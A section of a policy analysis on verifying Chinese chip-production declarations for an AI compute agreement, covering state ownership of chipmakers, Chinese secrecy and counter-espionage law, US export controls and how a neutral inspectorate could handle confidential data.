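JCET has a controlling shareholder with a 22.5% stake, while CXMT has none, even though state bodies hold more than 30% of it. Whether a shareholder counts as controlling depends largely on whether it can decide shareholder votes, alone or acting together with others. If a city, a province and a national fund each hold a separate stake, the company can truthfully report that nobody controls it.

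Board seats give a better idea of influence. When CXMT applied to list, four of its eleven directors came from state investors: two from the Big Fund, one from Anhui province's investment company and one from Hefei's. One of the two from the Big Fund had spent seven years as a deputy head of planning at the industry ministry.

The government can also influence a company without owning any of it. TechRadar reports that the US chipmakers' trade group estimated Huawei was receiving $30 billion from the central government and Shenzhen to build its chip network. Officials also help decide how advanced manufacturing capacity is allocated, which gives them leverage over private chip designers. A verifier mainly needs to know whether the government can dictate what a company reports, and a shareholder register only partly shows this.

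### The sceptic's argument

The case for ignoring the company has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A declaration needs confirmation from a source independent of the state that made it.
2. A company the state owns is not independent of the state.
3. The company's agreement therefore adds nothing.

Suppose China declares that a plant starts 20,000 advanced wafers a month. Suppose the government would declare this figure with a probability of 80% if it were true and 20% if the plant started more. The declaration then favours the claim 4 to 1. If SMIC reports from its own records and is just as reliable, a matching report from SMIC also favours the claim 4 to 1, and the two reports together favour it 16 to 1. Somebody who began with even odds would be 80% confident after the first report and 94% after the second.

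If a ministry dictates both reports, the second will match the first whether or not the figure is true, so the ratio stays at 4 to 1 and the confidence at 80%. More reports dictated by the ministry would not change either value, even if they came from twenty state-owned companies.

An outsider usually won't know whether anyone dictated the company's report. If the probability of dictation is $d$, and doesn't depend on whether the declared figure is true, the combined ratio is

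$$4 \times \frac{d + 0.8(1-d)}{d + 0.2(1-d)}$$

| Chance that the state dictated the company's report | Combined ratio | Confidence, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 10% | 11.7 to 1 | 92% |
| 50% | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 90% | 4.3 to 1 | 81% |
| 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The sceptic doesn't need to prove dictation, since a 50% chance of it already removes most of the value of the company's agreement.

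If a ministry dictates SMIC's report, the report will not contradict the declaration, so any contradiction must come from SMIC's own records. Such a contradiction counts 4 to 1 against the claim whatever the value of $d$, which is enough to cancel the declaration's support. Inspectors should therefore read company records mainly for figures that conflict with the declaration and give little weight to figures that match.

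### Evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word

The first premise holds for statements but is too strong for physical evidence. The random check of 59 lots described earlier would miss a 5% fraud only one time in 20. Honest records would always pass, so a clean result favours honesty over fraud on that scale by 20 to 1. That ratio is the same for state-owned and private factories, as long as the inspectors choose the lots and can recognise a false record.

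State control makes false records harder to recognise, because a government can tell several companies to falsify their books in the same way. If inspectors recognised only half the false records they checked, the same clean result would favour honesty by about 4.5 to 1.

Wang and colleagues describe how Hefei built a supply chain around CXMT, with two packaging and testing companies beside the factory and a gas plant on the site. One of the packagers, Xinfeng, gets more than 99% of its revenue from CXMT. Comparing CXMT's wafer count with Xinfeng's deliveries could reveal bookkeeping errors, but it would be a poor test of honesty because Xinfeng would risk nearly all its revenue by contradicting CXMT. Records from foreign suppliers of machines and chemicals would be better evidence, since Beijing can't dictate them.

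### Auditors and shareholders

SMIC is a listed company that answers to shareholders and customers as well as the state, so the second premise oversimplifies by treating it as an arm of the government. It had almost 297,000 registered shareholders at the end of June 2026. US customers supplied 7.8% of its third-quarter revenue, according to figures Ma reports, or about $250 million. Some of these customers might leave if inspectors caught SMIC making a false declaration.

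Ernst & Young's mainland Chinese arm, Ernst & Young Hua Ming, gave SMIC's 2025 accounts a clean opinion. That opinion supports SMIC's financial figures but is almost no evidence of what it produces. SMIC could make undeclared AI dies, sell them to Huawei and record all the payments correctly, and its accounts would be accurate even though its production declaration was false.

Auditors can also miss things. Ernst & Young Hua Ming judged SMIC's internal controls for 2024 effective, in a report that included the standard warning that controls may fail to prevent or detect misstatements. PwC's mainland firm approved the accounts of the main subsidiary of Evergrande, a property developer. Chinese regulators later found that the subsidiary had overstated its revenue by 564 billion yuan over two years.

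Legal liability gives SMIC another reason to be accurate. When it listed in Shanghai, it promised to compensate investors for losses caused by false statements or material omissions in its prospectus. Such liability can be expensive in China. In 2021 a court in Guangzhou ordered Kangmei Pharmaceutical to pay about 2.46 billion yuan to some 52,000 investors over false accounts. But SMIC's promise takes effect only after the securities regulator or another authority has found a misstatement, and any dispute goes to a Chinese court. These bodies would be unlikely to punish SMIC for a figure that the government had told it to give. Hong Kong law also lets investors sue over misleading disclosures, but they would have to show that the falsehood cost them money, and they might not have lost any if it hid a profitable production line.

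### When the state's owners disagree

State ownership is also divided among investors with different interests. Wang and colleagues write that Hefei's investment vehicles had no deadline for a return and kept funding CXMT through nearly a decade of losses. The Big Fund, however, has a timetable. Minsheng Securities analysts cited in Caixin's *SMIC Buys Out Chip Unit for $5.8 Billion in Consolidation Push* (2025) say its first phase is past its usual recovery period and has to withdraw and recycle its capital. In the first half of 2026 it cut its Hong Kong shares in SMIC by about 41%, though it also received new Shanghai shares in exchange for its stake in another SMIC plant.

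The central government doesn't always control its own investors. In 2022 China's anti-corruption agency investigated several of the Big Fund's senior managers, including its president, Ding Wenwu. Beijing may therefore be less able to coordinate a false story than sceptics assume, and it may sometimes receive false figures itself.

Differences between state bodies' interests matter most for records from before an agreement. A city that wanted a higher share price and a ministry that wanted more HBM had no common reason to invent the same wafer count. Once a treaty made that count a national security matter, the central government would have both a reason and the power to impose a single figure. The fact that these bodies acted independently in ordinary business is therefore weak evidence that they would do so under a treaty.

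### What company filings can contribute

State ownership sometimes forces a company to publish more. SMIC announced the SMIC South deal as a connected transaction, meaning one with major shareholders or their affiliates. The announcement lists each fund's stake and the new capital in a subsidiary that SMIC otherwise says little about. TrendForce adds that six state-owned banks backed the deal. An inspector could ask which machines the $7.8 billion bought and where they are.

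The same rules don't require SMIC to report its sales to Huawei, the customer whose figures would be most useful. SMIC does have to report its sales to CICT's subsidiary Datang and related companies, which came to $11 million in the first half of 2026. It would have to disclose a comparable figure for Huawei if Huawei owned a large enough stake in SMIC.

Filings are good for finding subsidiaries, investments and contradictions, especially if the company published them before anyone proposed limiting chips, but they can't confirm a wafer count if they don't include one.

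### State-owned nuclear operators

Nuclear inspectors have worked with state-owned operators for decades, and their system doesn't require operators to be independent of the state. Under the IAEA's standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, the state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and the agency checks them with its own measurements and observations.

South Africa is the most encouraging case. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared the enriched uranium that its state-owned Atomic Energy Corporation had made. The IAEA's first calculations suggested that the enrichment plant should have produced more than South Africa had declared. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. South Africa let inspectors go anywhere, interview people from the programme and study the plant's original operating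 records. The IAEA reworked its calculations and found the declared quantity consistent with those records, although South Africa had destroyed many documents about the weapons.

The state owned the nuclear operator in both South Africa and North Korea, so ownership can't explain why inspectors accepted South Africa's declaration but found North Korea's false within months. South Africa had daily records from years before the inspections and gave inspectors access when the figures didn't match, whereas North Korea refused access. South Africa also wanted to be believed because it was giving up its weapons and hoped to end its isolation. China would have no such motive if it expected an honest declaration to bring tighter export controls.

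A state can own a laboratory without knowing everything the laboratory does. In 2004 South Korea's government told the IAEA that scientists at a state institute had enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier, and said it had not known. If that was true, its earlier declarations were incomplete but not dishonest.

### What difference ownership makes

Ownership gives the Chinese government an extra way to make producers comply. It could order SMIC South to keep its scrapped wafers, open its logs and admit inspectors, and the funds that own most of the company would be unlikely to object. The United States has less power over private plants. Under its law on chemical weapons inspections, officials need a warrant if a company refuses entry. But the Chinese government could also use the same control to make managers report a false figure.

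Selling the state's shares would do little to make SMIC's statements more credible, because the government could still pressure the company through licences, loans and orders. For the same reason, a verifier doesn't need to determine who owns Huawei. It should treat Huawei's confirmation of a declaration much like SMIC's, as a repetition of the government's report, unless there is evidence that Huawei was free to disagree.

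What a state-owned chipmaker says after an agreement takes effect is generally not credible on its own, but inspectors can still verify its production using their own counts, evidence from foreign suppliers and records that predate the agreement. A treaty should also make the government answerable for a false figure from any producer, whether or not the government knew it was false. Otherwise Beijing could use its control of SMIC to shape the declaration, then cite SMIC's separate legal status if inspectors found undeclared wafers.

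## Chinese secrecy, data and counter-espionage law

China's secrecy, data and counter-espionage laws restrict companies and individuals far more than they restrict the government. An engineer who confirmed a figure in a production declaration could go to prison, but a Chinese negotiator would have much less basis for telling Washington that secrecy law rules out making the declaration.

### What each law forbids

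The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter that concerns national security and interests, that an authority has classified by the legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a limited time. Its categories include economic development, science and technology, so an advanced chip line's output could qualify. Employees may not illegally copy a classified figure or mention it in private messages, and the company may give it to a foreign body only under separate state rules.

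The 2024 revision added a warning about data that become secret when combined. The position of one wafer carrier is harmless, but a month of carrier logs would reveal how many wafers a production line started.

The revision also introduced "work secrets", matters that official bodies and certain "units" produce or obtain while performing their functions. These are not state secrets, but leaking them would do some harm. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* describes the revision mostly as clearer drafting. Even so, the category could cover a chipmaker with classified contracts, because "units" include any organisation that handles state secrets. However, China's 2023 rules for companies listing abroad refer more narrowly to the work secrets "of state organs". SMIC's own wafer count is therefore probably not a work secret, though a ministry's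 copy of it could be.

The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, also covers unclassified information. It prohibits stealing, prying into, buying or illegally providing state secrets, intelligence, or other documents and data related to national security and interests. It can apply even when the foreign party is not a spy agency. In minor cases, an individual faces up to 15 days' detention and usually a fine of up to 50,000 yuan ($7,000). The authorities can also expel a foreigner and bar them from returning for ten years.

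Serious cases fall under the Criminal Law. Passing state secrets or intelligence abroad normally carries five to ten years in prison, and the maximum is much higher. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court interpreted "intelligence" to include unpublished matters that concern national security and interests, so a wafer count could qualify even if it isn't marked secret.

Article 36 of the 2021 Data Security Law is narrower. It bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without approval from the competent Chinese authority. A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan ($700,000) and lose its licence if the consequences are serious.

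The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, also from 2021, forbids anyone to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese companies, and lets an injured company sue. The government can also freeze the assets of people and organisations involved in such measures and stop anyone in China from dealing with them (Squire Patton Boggs, *Dueling lists*, 2026). Rules issued in March 2025 by the State Council, China's cabinet, also let the government cut off their supply of data. A foreign analyst whose report helped put a factory on the Entity List could therefore become a target even if the analyst had never seen a classified document.

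### Changes in 2026

In April 2026 the State Council issued two more orders, which the law firm Debevoise (2026) describes as measures to counter foreign sanctions. Order 835 adds to the government's powers to retaliate against foreign companies that implement those sanctions.

Order 834, on supply-chain security, is more relevant to production figures. According to the Japanese export-control centre CISTEC, Article 13 lets the authorities act against unlawful collection of supply-chain information in China. Article 15 lets them question people and copy documents when a foreign organisation has harmed a Chinese company's supply chain by discriminating against the company or breaking off normal business with it. Article 13 covers only collection that is already unlawful, so it may change little by itself. But Faegre Drinker, in *China Doubles Down on Anti-Foreign Sanctions Efforts* (2026),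 expects new limits on collecting and exporting data in the "key sectors" the government will protect. The government has not yet named these sectors, but advanced chips are an obvious candidate.

In June, the Commerce Ministry followed with detailed procedures for supply-chain investigations, according to Akin's *China’s Mechanism for Industrial and Supply Chain Resilience and Security* (2026). New trade-secret rules also took effect that month. Digital Watch's *China tightens controls on technology leaks with updated secrecy laws* reports that they explicitly cover data and technical information. Since 20 August, companies that handle "important data", which requires a security assessment before export, have had to assess their data risks every year.

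### An engineer and the monthly wafer starts

Suppose a foreign inspector asks an engineer at SMIC South how many wafers the advanced line starts each month, and the engineer knows the answer is 20,000.

| Law | When it would forbid an answer | What could make the answer lawful |
|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law | An authority has classified the figure or the data behind it | Declassification, or approval to give it to the inspector |
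| Work-secret rules | The figure comes from an official function | Approval from the responsible body |
| Counter-Espionage Law | The figure bears on national security and the engineer has no authority to provide it | Official authorisation |
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | The inspector works for a foreign court or law-enforcement agency | Approval from the competent Chinese authority |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | The answer would help to enforce foreign sanctions | An agreement that bars this use, with matching Chinese rules |
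| Trade-secret rules | SMIC keeps the figure confidential | SMIC's consent |

The trade-secret rules are the most likely to apply, because SMIC doesn't publish output by production line, but they are also the easiest to satisfy. The Counter-Espionage Law is the most dangerous for an engineer who answers a foreigner's questions about output. Beijing treats advanced chips as a security matter, and the law's wording covers an unauthorised answer whether or not the figure is classified.

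Whether Article 36 applies depends on who employs the inspector. An export-enforcement agent from the US Commerce Department would almost certainly count as law enforcement, while an inspector from an international agency probably wouldn't. The sanctions law is harder to apply because the engineer can't know how the US government will use the number.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the State Secrets Law applies. The authorities publish the lists of what counts as secret only "within the relevant scope", which in practice can mean only to the officials who use them. Each body with classification authority must also draw up its own list, according to China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024). Secret documents must carry a mark, but an engineer asked about production may have worked out the answer from the factory's daily schedule rather than read it in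 a marked report.

SMIC could ask the national or provincial secrecy department for a ruling before the inspection. The law gives the engineer and the inspector no way to request one. In a criminal case, the secrecy department decides whether the information was a state secret or intelligence, and it may do so long after the conversation.

This uncertainty can have serious consequences. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison for buying a database of Chinese oil wells for his employer, a US energy consultancy. His defence said the authorities had classified the data only after the purchase. The database is similar to a list of production lines, since both describe where a strategic industry operates and how much it can produce.

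Chinese disclosure rules that took effect in July 2025 exempt listed companies from publishing state secrets and let them withhold some commercial secrets. SMIC may therefore have left the line out of its filings because the line's output is classified, because it is commercially sensitive, or because investors have no right to demand the information.

### Consulting firms and a former Samsung engineer

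In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American due-diligence firm, and detained five Chinese employees. In April they questioned staff at the Shanghai office of the consultancy Bain. In May state television showed raids on Capvision, which arranged paid calls between clients and industry experts, and accused the firm of helping foreign clients obtain secrets.

All three actions came before the revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect on 1 July 2023, so the older rules already gave the authorities enough power to act. Beijing's statistics bureau also fined Mintz about $1.5 million for conducting 37 "foreign-related statistical investigations" without approval. A foreign analyst who surveyed factory managers about their wafer starts could break the same rule, even if every answer was harmless. The authorities released the five Mintz employees in 2025.

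None of these cases is publicly known to have centered on chip output, though one in Hefei came closer. South Korean media reported that state security officers there detained a former Samsung engineer in December 2023 on suspicion of passing information about CXMT, where he had worked, to South Korea. He denied it and said he never had access to the company's core technology. China's foreign ministry confirmed in October 2024 that China had arrested a South Korean citizen for suspected espionage, but the information he allegedly passed on has not been made public. Cautious engineers therefore have reason to avoid discussing any facts about their work, because they can't tell from the case which ones are safe to share.

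### The listing of TechInsights

On 9 October 2025 China added TechInsights, whose teardowns had identified SMIC's processes, to its Unreliable Entity List along with 13 other foreign organisations. The Commerce Ministry's announcement, translated in CISTEC's *中国が米国の防衛関連企業やカナダの調査会社(日本子会社含む)等14社を信頼できないエンティティリストに追加* (2025), covers the Canadian parent and nine related companies. It contains three bans:

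- The listed organisations may not import from or export to China.
- They may not make new investments in China.
- Organisations and individuals in China may not deal or cooperate with them, and in particular may not send them data or sensitive information.

Earlier listings had mostly used the first two. CISTEC thinks MOFCOM added the third with TechInsights in mind, which is plausible because most of the other companies in the group were defence companies with less use for Chinese data. MOFCOM's spokesperson accused the group of military cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements" about China and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies, but did not say which accusation applied to which company. The last accusation presumably refers to TechInsights.

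TechInsights' listing appears to remain in force. On 9 November 2026 the ministry extended its suspension of some measures by two months, but only for 11 American companies it had listed in April 2025, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). The ministry's Chinese statement identifies the suspended measure as Announcement No. 7, whereas TechInsights is listed in Announcement No. 10. A listed company can apply for removal, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), but there is no public sign that TechInsights has succeeded.

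The bans don't prevent teardowns of phones bought abroad, but they would hamper a verification scheme that relied on factory samples. If inspectors chose TechInsights as their laboratory, SMIC could not lawfully send it a reference die or the matching wafer records without permission. The list's rules let Chinese companies apply for that permission, so Beijing could allow the work without removing TechInsights from the list.

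### The dispute over audit papers

China long refused to let American regulators inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, and that refusal is the best test of whether secrecy law can prevent access. Beijing objected partly because audit papers might contain state secrets. Rules from 2009 required the papers to stay in China and barred auditors from showing them to foreign regulators without approval.

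In 2011 the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), demanded that Deloitte's Chinese firm hand over documents about Longtop, a software company suspected of fraud. Deloitte refused, arguing that complying would break Chinese law and could send its partners to prison, and the SEC took it to court. China's securities regulator later gave the SEC a large volume of the documents Deloitte had withheld, and the SEC dropped its case in January 2014.

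A general solution took much longer. In 2013 the two countries agreed that the American audit regulator could request audit papers through Chinese agencies, but the regulator later complained that it wasn't getting them in time. The August 2022 agreement gave it the right to choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete papers and interview staff. China had not repealed the State Secrets Law or the article of its Securities Law that bars companies from giving such documents to foreign regulators without approval. The main change was Congress's threat to delist the companies. Beijing revised the 2009 rules only in February 2023, after the first inspections.

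Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange: PetroChina, Sinopec, China Life, the aluminium producer Chalco and a Sinopec subsidiary in Shanghai. They cited costs and low trading volumes, but the timing suggests that Beijing also wanted to keep sensitive companies out of future inspections. Two state-owned airlines followed in early 2023. The American regulator said leaving would not protect past audits from inspection.

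SMIC, the company that matters most for AI chips, had already left New York in 2019, also citing cost and low trading volume. The inspectors who worked in Hong Kong in 2022 were therefore unlikely to see its recent papers.

The dispute shows that Beijing can grant unusually full access under existing law when refusing would have serious enough consequences. It is weaker evidence that Beijing would open its most sensitive companies. A company can avoid inspection by giving up its New York listing, but a production agreement would achieve little if SMIC could leave it. The inspectors also read documents in Hong Kong, whereas a wafer count requires access to factories on the mainland.

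### Does the law make disclosure impossible?

Chinese law prevents an engineer acting alone from disclosing production figures and mostly prevents SMIC from doing so, but the government has at least three lawful ways to disclose them.

The Chinese government can declassify any chip production figures it has classified. The State Secrets Law lets the body that classified a matter, or its superior, lift the classification early. State Council regulations (2024) also forbid official bodies to classify anything that the law requires them to make public, so a statute requiring publication of chip output would stop agencies from classifying it.

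The government can instead keep the figures secret from the public and authorise their transfer to inspectors. The State Secrets Law allows official bodies to provide state secrets to foreign organisations under state rules, and the Counter-Espionage Law applies only when secrets are provided illegally. Information that China has promised another country to keep secret can also be a state secret under Chinese law, which would help protect any American figures Beijing received in return.

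Finally, China can legislate. Under its law on concluding treaties, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress must ratify any treaty that differs from existing statutes. The same committee passed the 2024 revision of the secrecy law, so it could approve an exception to its own rules.

China used domestic law to provide for chemical weapons verification. In December 1995, 16 months before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, the State Council issued regulations that require companies to report the controlled chemicals they make and use, and to accept government checks. Ministry rules from 1997, rewritten in 2018, provide for declarations and international inspections. The convention gives inspectors legal immunity and requires the organisation that employs them to protect confidential information. Its managed access provisions let the host cover sensitive equipment.

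A chip agreement could copy this arrangement. Companies would report wafer starts to a ministry, which would pass the figures to the inspectors. A regulation would specify which questions employees may answer. The engineer could then say "20,000" without having to guess whether the number was classified.

The chemical precedent is limited because chemical producers were not under sanctions intended to hold their industry back, and most of their products were less sensitive than China's best chips. China's 2023 Foreign Relations Law also states that carrying out a treaty must not harm national sovereignty, security or the public interest. Beijing could cite that clause to refuse an inspection after ratification. An agreement would need to specify the consequence of a refusal, such as counting the disputed production line at full capacity until inspectors can enter.

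New legislation would help least with information that the government wants to hide. The Counter-Espionage Law requires citizens to report spying and offers rewards for doing so, and the authorities can stop suspects from leaving the country. Employees in classified posts need approval to travel abroad, and restrictions on travel and new jobs continue for a period after they leave the post. Proposals to give whistleblowers asylum therefore depend on whether they can leave China.

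A treaty could require China to legalise reports to the inspectorate, but engineers would still have to trust local security officers to respect the exemption. Reporting an undeclared line would be especially risky, because the government would have authorised employees to discuss only the declared ones. Chinese law also gives an engineer at an accurately declared plant almost as much reason to avoid answering unapproved questions as one who is hiding a second line, so inspectors should not treat a refusal to answer as evidence of cheating.

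## Whether export controls and mutual disclosure can coexist

Beijing can change its own secrecy rules, but it can't control what Washington does with a declaration. An agreement on computing power needs China to say where it makes advanced chips, while US export controls are meant to stop China from making them. The argument that the two can't coexist has four steps:

1. An honest declaration reveals China's plants, equipment and suppliers.
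2. American officials would use the information to tighten the controls.
3. The Chinese government and its chipmakers expect this.
4. They will therefore not declare honestly while the controls last.

### What a declaration would give away

Whether the first step is true depends on how detailed the declaration is.

| Item | What inspectors could do with it | What export-control officials could do with it |
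|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts and yield | Calculate the number of dies | Judge how well the controls are working |
| Plant addresses | Visit the plants | Block shipments to them |
| Machines, by serial number | Check capacity and look for unrecorded lots | Block spare parts and trace who diverted a machine |
| Purchases | Check the plant's logs against invoices | Find suppliers to put on the Entity List |
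| Customers | Follow the chips | Find buyers to penalise |

A declaration could leave out machines, purchases and customers, but inspectors would need information on at least the machines and purchases to check the wafer count. Those details are also among the most useful for enforcing export controls.

Some evidence supports the second step too. Within two months of Reuters' report on Hua Hong's plans to make 7-nanometre chips at Fab 6, the US Commerce Department ordered a halt to some equipment shipments there. The department may have had its own evidence, but Chinese chipmakers could reasonably conclude that a plant loses its suppliers once outsiders learn what it makes.

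### The guidance on Ascend chips

Declaring Huawei's AI processors would also come close to admitting a breach of US law. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned companies about using them. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D and describes them as probably developed or produced in violation of US controls.

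BIS reasons that Chinese companies probably design such chips with American software, or make them on machines that depend on American technology. The designer would then need a US licence to send its design files to the factory, and the factory would need another to send the chips back. Without those licences, anyone who knowingly buys, stores, transports or uses the chips risks a fine or prison. The warning also covers other advanced AI chips from companies based in China.

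Under this presumption, an accurate declaration of Ascend chips would be a record of probable violations. China doesn't accept that American law governs a delivery from SMIC to Huawei, and its Commerce Ministry objected to the guidance (Broadband Breakfast, 2025). Washington already knows the chips exist, but the declaration would add quantities, dates and names that prosecutors could use against particular companies, including foreign suppliers with business in the United States.

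The guidance could even expose inspectors to enforcement action. BIS promises not to act against anyone who obtains a chip solely to analyse its technical capabilities. That would protect a laboratory doing a teardown, but probably not an inspector who seals and stores thousands of processors. BIS would therefore have to authorise the inspectorate's work.

### The controls in December 2026

Congress may soon pass stricter export controls. The MATCH Act would ban sales of key chipmaking machines, including those for immersion DUV lithography, to all of China. It would also restrict exports and technical support to every factory run by SMIC, Huawei, CXMT, Hua Hong and the flash memory maker YMTC, according to Senate Democrats. The aim is to stop these companies from buying equipment for an older plant and moving it to an advanced one (Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access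 to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*).

The bill had not become law by 5 December. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed it and two related bills, one on sales of AI chips and one on tracking them. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the three bills needed to be included. Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act so that companies such as ASML could service restricted machines in China with US permission.

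The U.S. chip export control bill would give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that five EU countries supported Dutch objections to the bill at a meeting on 30 November. Beijing had already denounced the plan in July, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

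An April committee text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would make it harder for officials to ignore a declaration. If agencies left a named company off the list of key chip factories, they would have to certify that the government had no information that the company qualified, and an honest declaration would be such information.

For the five companies it names, though, the MATCH Act could also weaken the argument that export controls and disclosure are incompatible. If every SMIC plant faces the same restrictions, SMIC loses less by admitting which plants make advanced chips. The risk from disclosure would shift to companies the bill doesn't name, such as packaging firms, Chinese toolmakers and Huawei's less visible partners. A declaration that mapped their business relationships could bring them under the controls.

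If its suspension ends in January, the Affiliates Rule would have a similar effect on firms owned by listed companies. The law lets the Bureau of Industry and Security change such rules without notice or public comment. The MATCH Act would be much harder to reverse because, once it passed, no president could lift its controls alone, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* A president could then tighten controls quickly after reading a declaration, but would need Congress's approval to relax some of them in exchange for a declaration.

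The November 2026 rule on remote access to American chips shows how close diplomacy and enforcement are, though it doesn't directly concern production declarations. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The treasury secretary was also speaking publicly for the AI dialogue with China that month.

### What the American side would have to reveal

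A mutual agreement would require the United States to account for its own supply of AI chips. TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan, with South Korean memory and Dutch and Japanese machines, so Washington would need information from companies and governments it doesn't control.

Beijing would object to anything that treated Taiwan as a separate state. The IAEA gets around this problem by describing its relations with the authorities in Taiwan as non-governmental, and it inspects nuclear material there even though Taiwan isn't a member. Chip inspectors could visit TSMC on similar terms.

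TSMC would still want to protect its yields and its allocation of capacity among customers. Nvidia's order volumes would help rivals and suppliers negotiate against it. Toolmakers' records show which machines each customer has, and so what it may be planning. Taiwan can also punish the disclosure of core chip technology to a foreign power with up to 12 years in prison.

Chip companies have withheld commercial details even from a friendly government. In September 2021, during a global chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked them about their stocks, order backlogs and the largest customers for each product. Answers were voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she had other ways to get the data. TSMC replied without giving customer-specific information, and Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly did the same. The department still received more than 150 replies and learned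 that chip buyers' median stock had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than five. The companies were therefore willing to contribute to useful aggregate data, but not to share the details a verifier would want.

US licence records would help verify which machines Chinese plants received. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars their public release unless the commerce secretary finds it to be in the national interest. The secretary could therefore allow them to be shared, but exporters gave the government this information on the understanding that it would stay secret.

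Intelligence is harder to share. If American officials knew SMIC's output from an employee or an intercepted message, quoting an exact figure could expose the source. In 1993, the United States let the IAEA show its board satellite photographs of the suspected North Korean waste sites. Satellite images are easier to share because the target already knows satellites pass overhead. They would show a new factory in Shenzhen, but not the yield on an existing production line.

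### Amnesty and barriers

The most direct answer to the confession problem is an amnesty, in which the United States would promise not to punish past acquisitions that China or its suppliers list in the opening inventory. TSMC would then have more reason to hand over its records of the dies that reached Huawei through Sophgo. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face US penalties of $1 billion or more over the matter.

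The amnesty would have to cover only acquisitions made before a past cutoff date, since otherwise smugglers would rush to bring in more parts while it was being negotiated. It would also favor companies that broke the rules over those that gave up business to obey them. And because it would waive penalties for past violations without preventing new restrictions, SMIC might escape a fine for a machine it had declared, then be unable to buy spare parts for it.

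Under BIS's November rule, data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster say the rule also makes contestable claims about whether past arrangements were legal. The rule is far short of an amnesty, because a company that came forward would be asking for a licence from an agency that might consider its earlier conduct illegal.

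A barrier between inspectors and enforcers would let inspectors use Chinese data to verify the agreement but bar the Commerce Department from using it for export controls. In the earlier invented example, tighter controls would cut output from 1.5 million processors a year to 700,000, a loss of 4 million over five years. If a barrier reduced the chance of that loss from 90% to 10%, the expected loss would fall from 3.6 million processors to 400,000, and the agreement would have to offer China far less to make honest disclosure worthwhile.

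American census law has a barrier of this kind, which normally forbids the Census Bureau from giving people's answers to other agencies. Congress suspended it in 1942, and the next year the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington. A later Congress could likewise suspend a barrier protecting chip data.

Proving that a barrier had worked would also be hard. If Washington restricted a declared plant a month after receiving the declaration, China would suspect that inspectors had passed on the address, even if American officials had known it for years. Washington could reduce this problem by sealing a dated list of suspected plants before reading the declaration, then later opening the relevant entry to show that it already knew about the plant.

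### Who would hold the data

Rival governments have exchanged more dangerous secrets directly. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Under the 1991 START treaty, they exchanged the numbers, types and locations of their missiles and bombers, and updated this information every six months. New START, which ran from 2011 until February 2026, kept that schedule and gave each missile and bomber its own identifier. The public saw only totals for the Russian side.

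This is a good precedent for confidentiality, but neither side could do much with the other's data short of war. Satellites had already found most of the bases, and knowing where a missile stood did not help anyone stop the factory from making another. By contrast, an export-control official who learns which etching machine SMIC depends on can block spare parts for it the next day.

A neutral body could collect plant-level data from both countries and keep it confidential. The IAEA's standard agreement with states without nuclear weapons obliges it to protect commercial and industrial secrets. A state can object to particular inspectors. It can also ask the agency to study especially sensitive design information on the state's premises, so the documents never leave. SMIC could likewise keep its machine list in a locked room and let inspectors study it there.

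The chemical weapons inspectorate grades confidential information by sensitivity and has a commission to settle disputes over leaks. But other member governments can obtain each country's declarations, because the convention expects them to judge one another's compliance. A chip agreement that copied this rule would still give the United States access to Chinese data. It would be safer for a chip inspectorate to tell governments only whether the figures balanced, and to release details of a plant only after finding a violation.

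Beijing would also have to believe that the inspectorate was neutral. In the 1990s Iraq accused UN inspectors of spying for the United States. In March 1999 *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the inspectors' remote monitoring system to intercept Iraqi military messages, without telling the UN commission in charge. Iraq had plenty to hide, and the charge was a convenient excuse for obstruction, but it could still be true. The damage was serious. Inspectors left before American and British air strikes in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years.

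Governments had lent the commission most of its staff. Its successor hired inspectors as UN employees, and its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them information in return. A chip inspectorate would also need to employ its own inspectors and refuse such trades. It would have to let the host examine every camera and reader, because the equipment in the *Post*'s account was part of the kind of system chip inspectors would rely on.

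### Totals and ranges

China could instead declare only a national total, or a range for each plant. This would protect addresses and equipment, but a total is difficult to check without visiting the plants behind it, and a range can hide a lot of production. If a plant declares between 15,000 and 25,000 wafer starts a month, the uncertainty is 10,000 wafers. At 54 good dies per wafer, as in the earlier example, that is enough for 270,000 two-die processors a month.

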